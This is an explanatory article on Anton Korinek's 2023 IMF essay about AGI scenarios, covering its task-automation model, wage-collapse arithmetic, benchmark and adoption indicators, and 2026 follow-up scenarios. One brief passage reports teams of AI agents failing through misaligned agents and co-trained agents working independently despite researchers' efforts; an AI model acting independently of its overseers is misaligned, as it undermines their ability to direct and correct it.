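# Anton Korinek's IMF Essay "Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future"

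## The essay and its three scenarios

Anton Korinek's *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* is a four-page essay on the economics of artificial intelligence (AI), published in the December 2023 issue of *Finance & Development*, the magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Korinek advised governments to base their economic plans on several scenarios for AI progress rather than a single forecast, and he described three. In the first, AI changes work much as earlier technologies did. In the second, machines can do all human work after 20 years, and in the third, they can do so within five. He wrote that policymakers should test how their economic and financial policies would perform in each scenario and reform the ones that would fail.

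Korinek was then a professor of economics at the University of Virginia and economics of AI lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Cole (2026) recounts in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* that he moved from research on financial crises to AI in 2015. He now leads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer set of three scenarios that runs to 2030.

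The "A(G)I" in the title stands for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Korinek defines as AI that can understand, learn and perform any intellectual task a human being can. Economists who study automation usually analyze the tasks that make up a job. A bookkeeper adds up columns, chases missing receipts and explains the accounts to the owner, and a machine may be able to do only one of these tasks. Automation means that a machine becomes able to do a task that previously needed a person. Capital includes these machines, along with buildings, computers and every other produced means of production. A country's income is divided between workers and the owners of capital, and the fraction that goes to workers is the labor share. The economic model behind the essay, from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), starts with a labor share of 66 percent. Full automation,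 when machines can do every task in human work, puts workers' income in doubt.

### Hinton's guess

Korinek begins with Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped lay the foundations of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. In May 2023, shortly after leaving Google, Hinton said AI might become more intelligent than people in 5 to 20 years. He had previously estimated 30 to 50 years, according to Analytics India Magazine.

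Hinton was unsure of the new range. In a *Guardian* interview that Technology Times republished, he gave the same 5 to 20 years but would not rule out a year or two, or 100 years. In a lecture in early 2024, he put the chance that AI would be smarter than people within 20 years at one half. That makes 20 years his median estimate, so the essay's slower AGI date is not an outer limit. He has since compared forecasting AI to driving in fog, and Fortune quotes him as saying he can see a year or two ahead but has no idea what will happen in ten years.

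Korinek's scenarios also broaden Hinton's claim. Hinton was talking about machines smarter than people. Korinek reports the range as a guess about AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task, and his scenarios then have AI performing all human work tasks, which include fitting boilers and lifting patients. A month before the essay came out, Korinek had been more careful in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future* (2023), a written statement to a US Senate forum, which included a qualification that the essay omits. The five-year scenario there covers only cognitive work, and he expected office jobs to disappear much faster than manual ones because robotics would have to catch up.

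Korinek acknowledges that some AI researchers are skeptical and that nobody knows whether progress will speed up or level off. He traces part of the disagreement to the question of whether there is a limit to how complex a task the human brain can perform.

### Does human work have an upper limit?

Korinek and Suh order the tasks that people do for a living from the simplest to the most complex. They measure complexity by the amount of computation a machine needs for the task, which can differ a great deal from how hard the task feels. Adding up a spreadsheet takes a machine almost no computation, while walking on two legs over rough ground takes a lot, although most people do it without thinking. As computers and algorithms improve, the frontier between the tasks machines can do and those that still need a person moves toward more complex tasks.

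On the unbounded view, workers always have more complex tasks to move to as machines take over the simpler ones. Korinek grants that this matches economic experience since the Industrial Revolution. The view does not strictly require the human brain to have infinite capacity because, as Korinek and Suh point out, a society might refuse to hand over certain tasks, such as some of those that priests, judges and lawmakers perform. People would then keep doing those tasks however good the machines became.

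On the bounded view, the most complex task a brain can do sets an upper limit on the complexity of human work, and the automation frontier will eventually reach that limit if it keeps moving. Korinek argues that there is a limit because the brain is a computing device, which turns sights, sounds and other sensations into actions, thoughts and emotions. He counts creativity and intuition among its outputs, since they also arise from neural circuits and biochemical reactions. Biology limits how much of this processing one brain can do. Senses and language also limit how fast people can share information, while AI systems can exchange it far faster.

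In the Senate statement, Korinek takes up a standard objection from economists who have studied earlier waves of technology, which is that for two hundred years the economy has created new jobs whenever machines took over old ones. He replies that new jobs are new combinations of old abilities. Korinek and Suh give the example of prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI systems. The job is recent, but it consists of deciding what output one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people could do long before chatbots existed. A machine that had acquired every such ability would match people at both today's jobs and the next decade's.

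I think this reply works against the bare appeal to history.

 It does not show that machines will acquire all the abilities in question, and that is what the skeptics doubt.

We also can't infer when AGI will arrive from the brain's finite capacity. Korinek writes that by many measures the computational complexity of leading AI models is already close to that of the brain. For the brain's finite capacity, he and Suh cite Carlsmith (2020), whose *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* gives a range of estimates. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. The Fugaku supercomputer was already running at about 400 times the lower figure in 2020, but it was not an AGI.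 Carlsmith explains that creating and training the software is a substantial challenge of its own.

The two figures also differ by a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings. That would take about 40 years if computing power doubled every two years, as in Moore's law for chips, but only ten if it doubled every six months, the recent pace for the computation used to train leading AI systems.

### The three scenarios

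The traditional scenario assumes the unbounded view of human work. AI raises productivity and automates a range of cognitive tasks, and the workers it displaces move to new jobs that are on average more productive than their old ones. The baseline scenario assumes the bounded view, with AI advancing gradually until it can perform all human work tasks after 20 years. The aggressive scenario follows the same path in five years. In both AGI scenarios, output grows much faster than today, while wages rise at first and then collapse.

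Counting from publication, full automation arrives at about the end of 2028 in the aggressive scenario and about the end of 2043 in the baseline scenario. These dates are assumptions, so the model's results are not evidence for them. Korinek and Suh state that they set the time to full automation at 5 and 20 years "following Hinton's predictions", and they then use the model to calculate what would happen to output and wages.

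In each scenario, 39 percent of tasks still need people at the start. Korinek and Suh chose this figure so that the model would reproduce a realistic labor share. In the traditional scenario, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. In the AGI scenarios, the share of tasks that need people falls linearly to zero. The percentages below follow from these assumptions and show how quickly the three scenarios diverge.

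| Scenario | View of human work | Full automation | Tasks needing people after 5 years | Tasks needing people after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Unbounded | Never | 37% | 32% |
| Baseline | Bounded | End of 2043 | 29% | 0% |
| Aggressive | Bounded | End of 2028 | 0% | 0% |

If human work is bounded but full automation takes 100 years, 31 percent of tasks would still need people after 20 years, compared with 32 percent in the traditional scenario. Hardly anyone living through those 20 years could tell the two scenarios apart. For a finance ministry's planning, most of the difference between the scenarios therefore comes from the assumed speed of automation rather than the answer to the philosophical question about the brain.

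The essay's three scenarios do not include AGI in ten years, 40 years or a century. Korinek presents them as spanning a wide range of outcomes but does not claim that they cover all of them. He and Suh also modelled a fourth case, which he left out of the essay, in which AI automates a large share of tasks within a few years but cannot take over a long tail of others. Wages in that case collapse and later recover. The omission is awkward because a government would want different policies for a temporary collapse than for a permanent one.

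Korinek gave each of the three scenarios a probability of more than 10 percent, while calling himself highly uncertain. These minimums do not rank the scenarios, since they would allow a probability of 75 percent for either the traditional scenario or the aggressive one. The word "baseline" is misleading here, because forecasters commonly use it for the outcome they consider most likely, and Korinek never says that AGI in 20 years, his baseline scenario, is the most likely. The two AGI scenarios exclude each other, so his estimates imply a combined probability of more than 20 percent for them.

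### The case for hedging

Korinek compares taking all three scenarios seriously to diversifying investments. An investor who does not know which assets will do well spreads money across several, giving up some potential return to limit losses. He argues that governments should likewise prepare for several outcomes, because leading experts disagree so widely about the future of AI. Working through the scenarios also makes the risks and opportunities more tangible and gives officials contingency plans.

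Unlike an investor, who can own a little of everything, a country cannot run three tax systems at once. But it can look for measures that cost little if the traditional scenario comes true and help a great deal if AGI arrives. In his Senate statement, Korinek gave the example of a very small basic income that could grow if needed. He opposed a large one under current conditions, arguing that existing programs target help better and cost less.

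How much hedging is worthwhile depends on the probability of AGI, and Korinek's lower bounds are enough to settle only some decisions. For example, a reform that costs $1 billion and would save $10 billion if AGI arrived within 20 years pays for itself on average at any probability above 10 percent, so Korinek's combined figure of more than 20 percent justifies it. A reform with the same cost that would save only $2 billion needs a probability above 50 percent, so a government can't decide on it knowing only that the probability exceeds 20 percent. Korinek proposed that teams of experts regularly revise the probabilities as evidence came in from AI benchmarks, investment, adoption and the labor market.

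## How the model turns automation into wages and labor's share

In the essay, Korinek charts only output and the wage workers would earn in a competitive market. The labor share comes from the working paper behind the essay, where Korinek and Suh set out the full model.

### From tasks to wages

The automation frontier moves toward more complex tasks at a steady exponential pace, representing growth in computing power. Korinek and Suh set its path in advance, so nothing in the economy changes its pace. Φ is the share of tasks below the frontier, which either machines or people can do.

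The economy has a stock of capital, K, and a workforce, L. Firms spread the capital evenly over the automated tasks and the workers evenly over the rest. How much a shortfall in one task hurts total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set it at 0.5, and at any value below one each task is a bottleneck for the others. With an elasticity of 0.5, their production function reduces to

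Y = A ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

where Y is output and A is the general level of productivity. The first term in the brackets is the drag on output from the machine tasks, and the second is the drag from the human tasks. Labor's share of income is the second term divided by the sum of the two. In other words, workers earn a large share when human work is the tighter bottleneck.

Automation spreads capital over more tasks and concentrates workers in fewer. Output rises as long as there is more capital per automated task than labor per human task. The extra output pushes wages up by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, but competition among more workers for those tasks pushes wages down. The upward effect is stronger at first, when few tasks are automated and capital is plentiful, but the downward effect later dominates, so wages rise and then fall.

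The fall stops when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L). Workers are then spread as thickly over the human tasks as capital is over the machine tasks, and labor is no longer scarce. If automation goes further, firms assign some workers to tasks that machines can also do. One more worker then adds as much output as one more unit of capital, so both earn A, and output is A × (K + L). This threshold does not depend on the elasticity of substitution, so wages collapse before full automation even if tasks are very poor substitutes for one another.

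### A worked example

Korinek and Suh start their simulations with A = 0.5, K = 4.6, L = 1 and 60.8 percent of tasks automated. The table applies their formulas to these values, holding capital fixed. The rounded results are calculated from the model and do not appear in the paper. Since L = 1, the wage equals workers' total income.

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Capital income | Labor share |
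|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% (wage peak) | 1.99 | 1.42 | 0.58 | 71% |
| 61% (starting point) | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.73 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 1.38 | 46% |
| 82% and above | 2.80 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 18% |

The threshold is 4.6/5.6, or 82 percent. Between the starting point and the threshold, output grows by almost a third while the wage falls by 64 percent. The starting point is slightly past the wage peak, so without new investment, any further automation lowers wages. Korinek and Suh did not choose the starting values to locate the peak, so this is weak evidence about today's economy.

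The size and timing of the fall in wages depend on the model's inputs. In another illustration, with ten units of capital per unit of labor and an elasticity of 0.2, wages rise until about 80 percent of tasks are automated and then fall by about 85 percent.

Korinek's most hopeful claim in the essay is that it should be possible to design institutions that compensate workers, because the same force drives the takeoff in output and the collapse in wages. In *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, which trains public officials, he also proposed using a slice of the extra output for compensation. In the example, capital owners gain 1.57 and workers lose 0.90 between the starting point and the threshold. A government could restore workers' old income with 39 percent of capital income, and the owners would still have almost twice what they started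 with. Such compensation is possible for any starting values in the basic model, since automation never reduces total output there.

The model doesn't address whether a government would or could do this. Korinek and Suh assume a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so the collapse in wages only shifts its income from labor to capital. In a real country, many people own almost no capital, and some of the capital that displaces them may belong to foreigners whom their government cannot easily tax.

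There is also a tradeoff between compensation and investment at first. Under the paper's parameters, the household eventually invests 56 percent of output. If it invested that much as soon as the wage reached 0.50, only 1.23 would be left for everyone to consume, less than workers alone earned before. The tradeoff eases as the economy grows, because output doubles about every four years after full automation.

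### The race between automation and investment

In the simulations, automation raises the return on capital, so the household invests more, and the extra capital makes labor scarcer again relative to capital. Whether wages rise depends on whether capital accumulates faster than automation advances.

In the traditional scenario, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages roughly keep up. In the baseline scenario, wages grow slightly at first but collapse before full automation, after which output growth settles at 18 percent a year. In the aggressive scenario, which has a five-year timetable, wages collapse after about three years. They would collapse after 2.7 years if capital were fixed, so investment barely delays the collapse in this scenario.

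In Korinek and Suh's fourth case, a long tail of tasks stays human, for reasons such as law or culture. Wages collapse as in the aggressive scenario, but capital keeps accumulating, and around year 9 labor becomes scarce again and wages start to grow. If 10 percent of tasks stayed human, labor would become scarce again once there were more than nine units of capital for each unit of labor. Korinek included this case in a later overview, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), where he warned that fast automation can lower wages even if it is never complete.

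Korinek and Suh derive how fast automation can go before it hurts wages in the long run, assuming the economy never runs out of human tasks. The result depends on the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With the paper's parameters, the turning points are 9 and 18 percent. The table gives the long-run outcomes for four speeds, calculated from their formulas.

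| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Output growth | Wage growth | Labor share tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (traditional scenario) | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| 20% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

At automation rates of up to 9 percent, faster automation is good for wages because there is enough capital to equip every newly automated task. Between 9 and 18 percent, there is too little capital to equip them all, and wage growth slows. Above 18 percent, wages fall to A and stay there.

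The third row corrects an apparent error in the paper. The March 2024 text states that the labor share tends to one between the two turning points, and so does *AGI Scenarios*, the copy hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI. But if output grows by 18 percent a year and wages by 12 percent, labor's share must shrink toward zero. Korinek and Suh's own formula for slower automation also gives a share of zero at exactly 9 percent. The proof in their appendix rules out the only case in which the share would tend to one, and the error seems to have arisen when they matched the proof's cases to the proposition's. The error doesn't affect the results for wages.

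With the correction, the model allows wages to grow without limit while workers' share of income vanishes. Ray and Mookherjee (2021) reached a similar result with a different argument in *Growth, Automation and the Long Run Share of Labor*. They start from the fact that people can keep adding to their capital but can't clone themselves. As capital accumulates, it drives further automation, and the labor share tends to zero even though real wages may rise indefinitely.

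A falling labor share is therefore a poor warning sign for wages. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that a decline in the share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on the ratio of capital to labor. When the share is above that level, more automation raises wages. In Korinek and Suh's example, the wage-maximizing share is 71 percent and the economy starts at 66 percent, so more automation lowers wages for a given ratio of capital to labor. The disagreement is largely about whether today's labor share is above or below the level that maximizes wages.

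### What could keep wages up

The model assumes an efficient economy in which firms automate a task as soon as they profitably can. Korinek warns in the essay that organizational frictions, regulation and chip shortages may all slow the rollout of AGI. He and Suh examine a chip shortage by supposing that AI suddenly becomes able to do a batch of tasks before firms have the computers to run it. People keep doing the work at first, which delays the fall in wages. Wages then fall as firms install more computers, until the last workers have left those tasks, and after that they rise with further investment. A slow rollout also gives capital time to accumulate, which helps wages, but they still fall if machines eventually do everything.

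The model also leaves out the time and income people lose between jobs. It assumes workers are interchangeable, except in an extension where they differ in the most complex task they can do. In that extension, the wages of the least skilled workers fall to the return on capital first, while workers who can do tasks that have not yet been automated may see their pay rise sharply. Korinek and colleagues have since built a model in which displaced workers must search for jobs in other occupations.

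Korinek also writes that the jobs a society chooses to keep human, such as those of priests and judges, could sustain demand for human labor in perpetuity. He calls them "nostalgic" jobs. In the model, if 5 percent of tasks stayed human forever and nothing else limited growth, the long-run wage would be about 49, or 35 times its starting level. This result depends on the elasticity of 0.5, which makes the work of priests and judges a bottleneck for the whole economy. It would not hold if people were content with less of that work and more of everything else. These jobs may also not stay human. Korinek and Suh note that it may become untenable to leave rulings to human judges if AI judges are demonstrably fairer, and that people may be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one.

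Korinek and Suh simulate a government that limits automation in the baseline scenario to maximize wage growth. It has no reason to intervene for the first 14 years. After that, it holds automation to a constant rate (9 percent of the remaining human tasks a year under their parameters), and wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually amounts to almost all that full automation would have made possible. Taxing capital to compensate workers would be far cheaper, if it were politically feasible.

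Land, minerals and other resources in fixed supply make the outlook for workers worse. When Korinek and Suh give such a resource 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the traditional scenario, and labor loses its scarcity after 25. The fixed resource reduces the return on investment, so capital stops growing and automation catches up with it. Wages end at 0.14 under the paper's parameters, compared with 0.50 in the main AGI scenarios.

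If AI also does research, wages rise instead, because productivity, A, rises and the wage after the collapse equals A. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, growth keeps accelerating and output becomes infinite soon after year 10. They do not take this literally and expect scarce resources to eventually hold back both production and research. But they have no model that combines scarce resources with automated research, so their work leaves the long-run wage after AGI an open question.

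Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model a bottleneck in the physical world. They divide the economy into intelligence tasks, which can be done remotely, and physical tasks, which require a body on the spot and are still needed however good intelligence gets. As AI takes over the intelligence tasks, workers move into physical ones, where they compete with each other but also benefit from abundant intelligence. If the stocks of AI and physical capital are fixed, wages rise and then fall, much as in Korinek and Suh's model. If AI capital doubles every six months during a five-year transition, wages rise throughout the transition and then level off.

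This is a good reason to doubt that automating office work alone would cause a collapse. It does not contradict the essay's AGI scenarios, because Kording and Marinescu assume physical work continues to need people, while Korinek assumes machines learn to do it. Their numbers also provide little independent evidence, because they take the capital-labor ratio of 4.6 from Korinek and Suh and set two other parameters to make wages rise and then fall. With a greater weight on physical work, wages rise throughout, even when capital is fixed.

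*We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), appears to contradict the predicted wage collapse. It models an economy in which computers can do all work and computing power grows without limit. Workers end up earning the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Their share of income tends to zero, but their total wages never fall below their level before AGI.

In the proof, a group of workers moves to a hypothetical zone without AI and produces as people did before, so they could earn at least the old wage there. If they earned more in the zone than outside it, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. The wage outside must therefore be at least as high as the old one. Restrepo grants that the argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, since the zone would have to compete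 for them.

The old economy in this proof has no computing power and no automation. In a reply titled *Discussion* (2025), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian point out that today's workers start from partial automation, and that it is unclear whether moving from there to full automation would benefit them. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage starts at 1.40 and falls to 0.50 under AGI, a loss of 64 percent. The wage is also 0.50 when no tasks are automated, so workers under AGI earn the same as they would in an economy without machines.

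## What the essay's warning signs show in late 2026

Korinek named four kinds of indicator policymakers should watch to tell which scenario is unfolding: technical benchmarks, investment in AI, adoption across the economy, and productivity and labor-market data. He didn't say what values of these indicators would point to each scenario. Korinek and Suh's model partly fills this gap, because its assumed automation paths imply how far along each scenario should be in December 2026, three years after the essay came out.

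| Scenario | Tasks that still need people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 38% | Growing roughly in line with output |
| Baseline | 33% | Growing slightly |
| Aggressive | 16% | Collapsing |

Wages are not collapsing. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues described AI's labor market effects as relatively muted so far, despite rapid growth in AI use. The aggressive scenario's wage path has therefore turned out wrong, at least if its timeline is counted from December 2023. This doesn't establish that the technology is behind schedule, because real firms automate more slowly than those in the model.

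### Benchmarks and real work

The scenarios differ in the share of human tasks that machines can do, so an ideal benchmark would measure that share. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, instead combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On November 11, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous high. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equaled about four months of progress at that rate.

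There is no sign here of the plateau that Korinek thought possible in 2023. But AI keeps improving in the traditional scenario too, and nobody can convert 174 points into a share of human work.

Epoch AI has also tested AI models more directly, on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with the two newest models and four others, and none met the standard for an employee. Someone still has to find and fix what is wrong with each result, so a score of 65 percent doesn't mean that AI can take over 65 percent of the work. Eleven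 desk tasks at one research group are a small sample, though.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why ordinary benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is. Designers often calibrate the benchmarks against earlier models rather than people, the benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

In his 2024 lecture at the Joint Vienna Institute, Korinek added the automation of research breakthroughs to his list of signals. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an early test of this. Owen and Bye asked AI models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of that technique's gain and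 Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

That is far from automated AI research, but the test covers only one technique, and newer models have overtaken both of these. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation group METR on November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Governments that rely on benchmarks for warning may therefore learn less from them when they most need the information.

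### Why high scores may not change the economy

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), economists and computer scientists at Google DeepMind, question whether tests of a single AI agent can reveal much about the economy. They argue that organizations are the unit that matters, since firms compete as organizations. They distinguish competence (skill at particular tasks) from coordination (the ability to work with others).

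In their worked example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse scores. A weak skill limits overall competence, so either worker alone has a competence of only 1.8, the harmonic mean of the two scores. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 on both tasks would be more competent than either worker alone but less competent than the firm.

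Competence and coordination also affect firms differently. In the example, output per worker is

L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^c ÷ (1 + m)

where m is the number of workers, L is competence, c is average coordination, and φ is a constant, set at 1.75, for the gains from dividing up the work. If c is below one, output per worker peaks when m is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1. L doesn't appear in that expression, so more competent workers make a firm more productive without changing its best size. At a coordination level of 0.75, which the coders and writers have, the best size is 6. It is 34 at a level of 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. From 1 upwards, output per worker keeps rising however large the firm becomes, and a giant firm of AI agents could suddenly outcompete human ones.

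Imas and colleagues think today's AI coordinates poorly. They cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found that teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks because of problems such as lost context and misaligned agents. They also report that OpenAI researchers still struggle to stop agents that train together from working independently. Imas and colleagues think this poor coordination helps explain why AI can match people in many domains while employment and market structure hardly change.

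Korinek called benchmarks the most direct measure of how well AI performs labor tasks, and they may well be. But as Imas points out, most benchmarks don't yet track coordination, so a government could watch scores rise for years with little economic effect and then miss the improvement that sets off a rapid change. Researchers could build benchmarks that track coordination.

The threshold comes from a simple formula that its authors admit is a little ad hoc, and they present their results as scenarios, not forecasts. AI's economic effects may also be small because firms still use it for very little of their work, rather than because of poor coordination.

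### Investment and adoption

In the traditional scenario, investment grows roughly in line with the economy, while in the AGI scenarios it takes a growing share of output. In *Anton Korinek* (Sablik 2025), Korinek said the United States was spending the equivalent of the Apollo space program or more on AI. This rough comparison, from September 2025, fits either a technology boom or the early years of an AGI scenario.

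The September 2026 model by Korinek and colleagues can be used to calculate how much investment would be enough to tell the difference. Its three cases for 2030 are modest, substantial and extreme change. Before AI, the capital stock in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, and by 2030 AI has raised it by 2, 14 or 56 percent. Investors must therefore supply extra capital worth about one month of GDP in the modest case, six months in the substantial case and two years in the extreme case.

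Spending on the scale of Apollo is a tiny fraction of two years of GDP. Companies must build data centers before they can use them to replace workers, so the extreme case should show up in investment before it shows up in unemployment.

The best official figures on AI adoption come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In late 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. Workers at 23 percent of firms used generative AI in their own tasks. These percentages overstate how much work AI does, since a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for only a few tasks.

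Korinek and colleagues adjust for this. They estimate from work-related use of Claude that 14 percent of tasks were within AI's practical reach in mid-2026, and they assume that people used it for a tenth of the work on those tasks, which implies that AI was involved in 1.4 percent of work. By 2030, that share reaches 4 percent in the modest case, 12 percent in the substantial case and 30 percent in the extreme case. It would have to double about every 28 months to reach the modest figure, every 14 months to reach the substantial one and every nine to ten months to reach the extreme one. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that near-daily AI use had more than doubled, but frequency of use is a poor measure of how much of people's work AI does.

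The starting figure of 1.4 percent is uncertain because it depends on one company's product and a judgment about diffusion. Even if the true figure were three times as high, low use would be enough to explain why AI has not transformed the economy, however well AI agents coordinate.

### Productivity, wages and jobs

Korinek expected AI's effects to appear last in the macroeconomic data, and the 2026 estimates support this. If AI is involved in 1.4 percent of work and raises productivity there by 35 to 57 percent, as Korinek and colleagues assume, it has so far raised total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital) by roughly 0.3 percent. Total factor productivity normally grows by about 1 percent a year, so AI's effect equals a few months of ordinary growth, which is too small to detect in national statistics.

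The labor market looks normal too. The model's starting point, based on US data for 2025, has an unemployment rate of 3.8 percent overall and 2.9 percent in the cognitive occupations that AI affects most. Its labor share of 60 percent is a conventional value for the United States, not a new measurement. Studies of starting wages in the occupations most exposed to AI have mixed results.

Korinek and colleagues think the muted data could mean either that AI's effects will stay small or that they are the beginning of something much larger. It is too early to tell which from the data, because the three cases are almost identical up to mid-2026 and nearly all of their divergence comes after 2027. Wages would also have changed little by now in the essay's traditional and baseline scenarios from 2023, so today's labor data count against only its aggressive scenario.

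It is unclear whether AI would affect wages or employment first. Imas expects wages to move first. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the order depends on how quickly wages adjust. In the model's extreme case, if pay in cognitive occupations adjusts freely, it ends 42 percent below its path without AI, and unemployment in those occupations stays below 3 percent. If pay adjusts very slowly, it ends 3 percent above that path, but 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. A government that watches only wages or only unemployment could therefore miss most of the damage.

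### How the forecasts have moved

In October 2024, Korinek still gave each of his three scenarios a probability of more than 10 percent. But his slides for the Joint Vienna Institute put AGI three to five years away in the fast scenario instead of five, which means between late 2027 and late 2029. They also listed expert estimates of 3 to 20 years, while he had earlier used Hinton's range of 5 to 20.

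In the Complexity Science Hub interview *Leading expert Anton Korinek weighs in*, which seems to date from about the same time as the essay, Korinek called it highly likely that AI would be able to perform all human cognitive functions within 20 years, and probable within ten. "Probable" suggests better-than-even odds of AGI by about 2034, well above the essay's combined minimum of 20 percent. He also thought it likely that robots would be able to do all physical tasks within 20 years.

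By September 2025, Korinek had told Sablik that his best guess was that the leading AI companies were "not too wrong" about their public timelines, though it might take a little longer than they expected. He gave no numerical odds. He was then on the economic advisory council of Anthropic, one of those companies. In the September 2026 paper, he and his coauthors assign no probabilities to their cases and write that none can be ruled out.

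Other views still differ widely. Hong and colleagues report that Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job in February and found that AI failed every task, but forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. The economist Tyler Cowen accepts that very powerful AI is coming but doubts that AGI is a well-defined concept. In his July talk at Google DeepMind, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Cowen (2026) described progress as a continuum rather than a discrete point.

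If Cowen is right, the essay's dates for AGI are less meaningful than they look. Its economic argument would still hold, because the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model doesn't require full automation.

The public is just as divided. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and found that 39 percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40 percent thought it never would.

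### The 2026 scenarios and the missing wage collapse

The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, where Korinek now works, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In the paper's model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of US workers. Each scenario combines assumptions about how much work AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity, and how often it replaces workers rather than assisting them.

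| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work involving AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
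| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme case, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. If GDP without AI is 100, workers receive 60. With AI, GDP is 132 and workers receive 45 percent of it, or about 60. Nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises by 81 percent.

Cognitive workers' total pay falls by 31 percent, and other workers gain nearly the same amount of money. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore the cognitive workers' income, and they say compensation on this scale for technological change would be unprecedented.

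This outcome is much milder than the wage collapse in the essay, mainly because automation is far from complete. AI is involved in just under half of cognitive work by 2030, and the model includes no advances in robotics. The work of electricians and builders becomes scarcer relative to everything else the economy can produce, so their pay rises, and some displaced office workers can eventually move into those trades. In the essay's AGI scenarios, machines learn to do that work too, so workers can't escape automation by switching to it. The 2026 paper therefore doesn't overturn the earlier result. Its projections stop at 2030 largely because the model leaves out robots.

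The near-perfect balance in total labor income is also partly a coincidence. It depends on how readily investors supply more capital when returns rise, which Korinek and colleagues represent with an elasticity of 3. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would imply a lower value, but argue that world markets can finance computing equipment quickly. If the elasticity is 1, GDP rises by 21 percent and the labor share falls to 41 percent, so total labor income is about 17 percent lower than without AI. If capital is available without limit at the normal return, labor income is about 17 percent higher than without AI.

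The economist Alex Tabarrok uses the central figures to argue, in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), that workers can receive a smaller share of a much larger economy and still be no worse off as a group. He extended the model to ten years and found that only the modest case required any net transfer to labor as a whole.

Tabarrok also thinks the paper makes adjustment look too hard. An accountant who retires doesn't need to retrain, and a young person can choose nursing over accounting without being unemployed. Governments could replace some taxes on wages with taxes on consumption, which capital owners would help to pay. He estimates that each dollar shifted this way saves workers 55 cents when labor's share of income is 45 percent. He adds that the United States expanded unemployment benefits to about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020.

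Retirement would help absorb job losses over a decade, but much less in the first few years of the extreme case. If a career lasts 40 years, about 9 percent of cognitive workers retire between mid-2026 and 2030, while cognitive employment falls by 21.5 percent. Tabarrok concedes that retirement and entry make little difference by 2030. Compensation would require 9 percent of GDP, much more than the emergency benefits of 2020.

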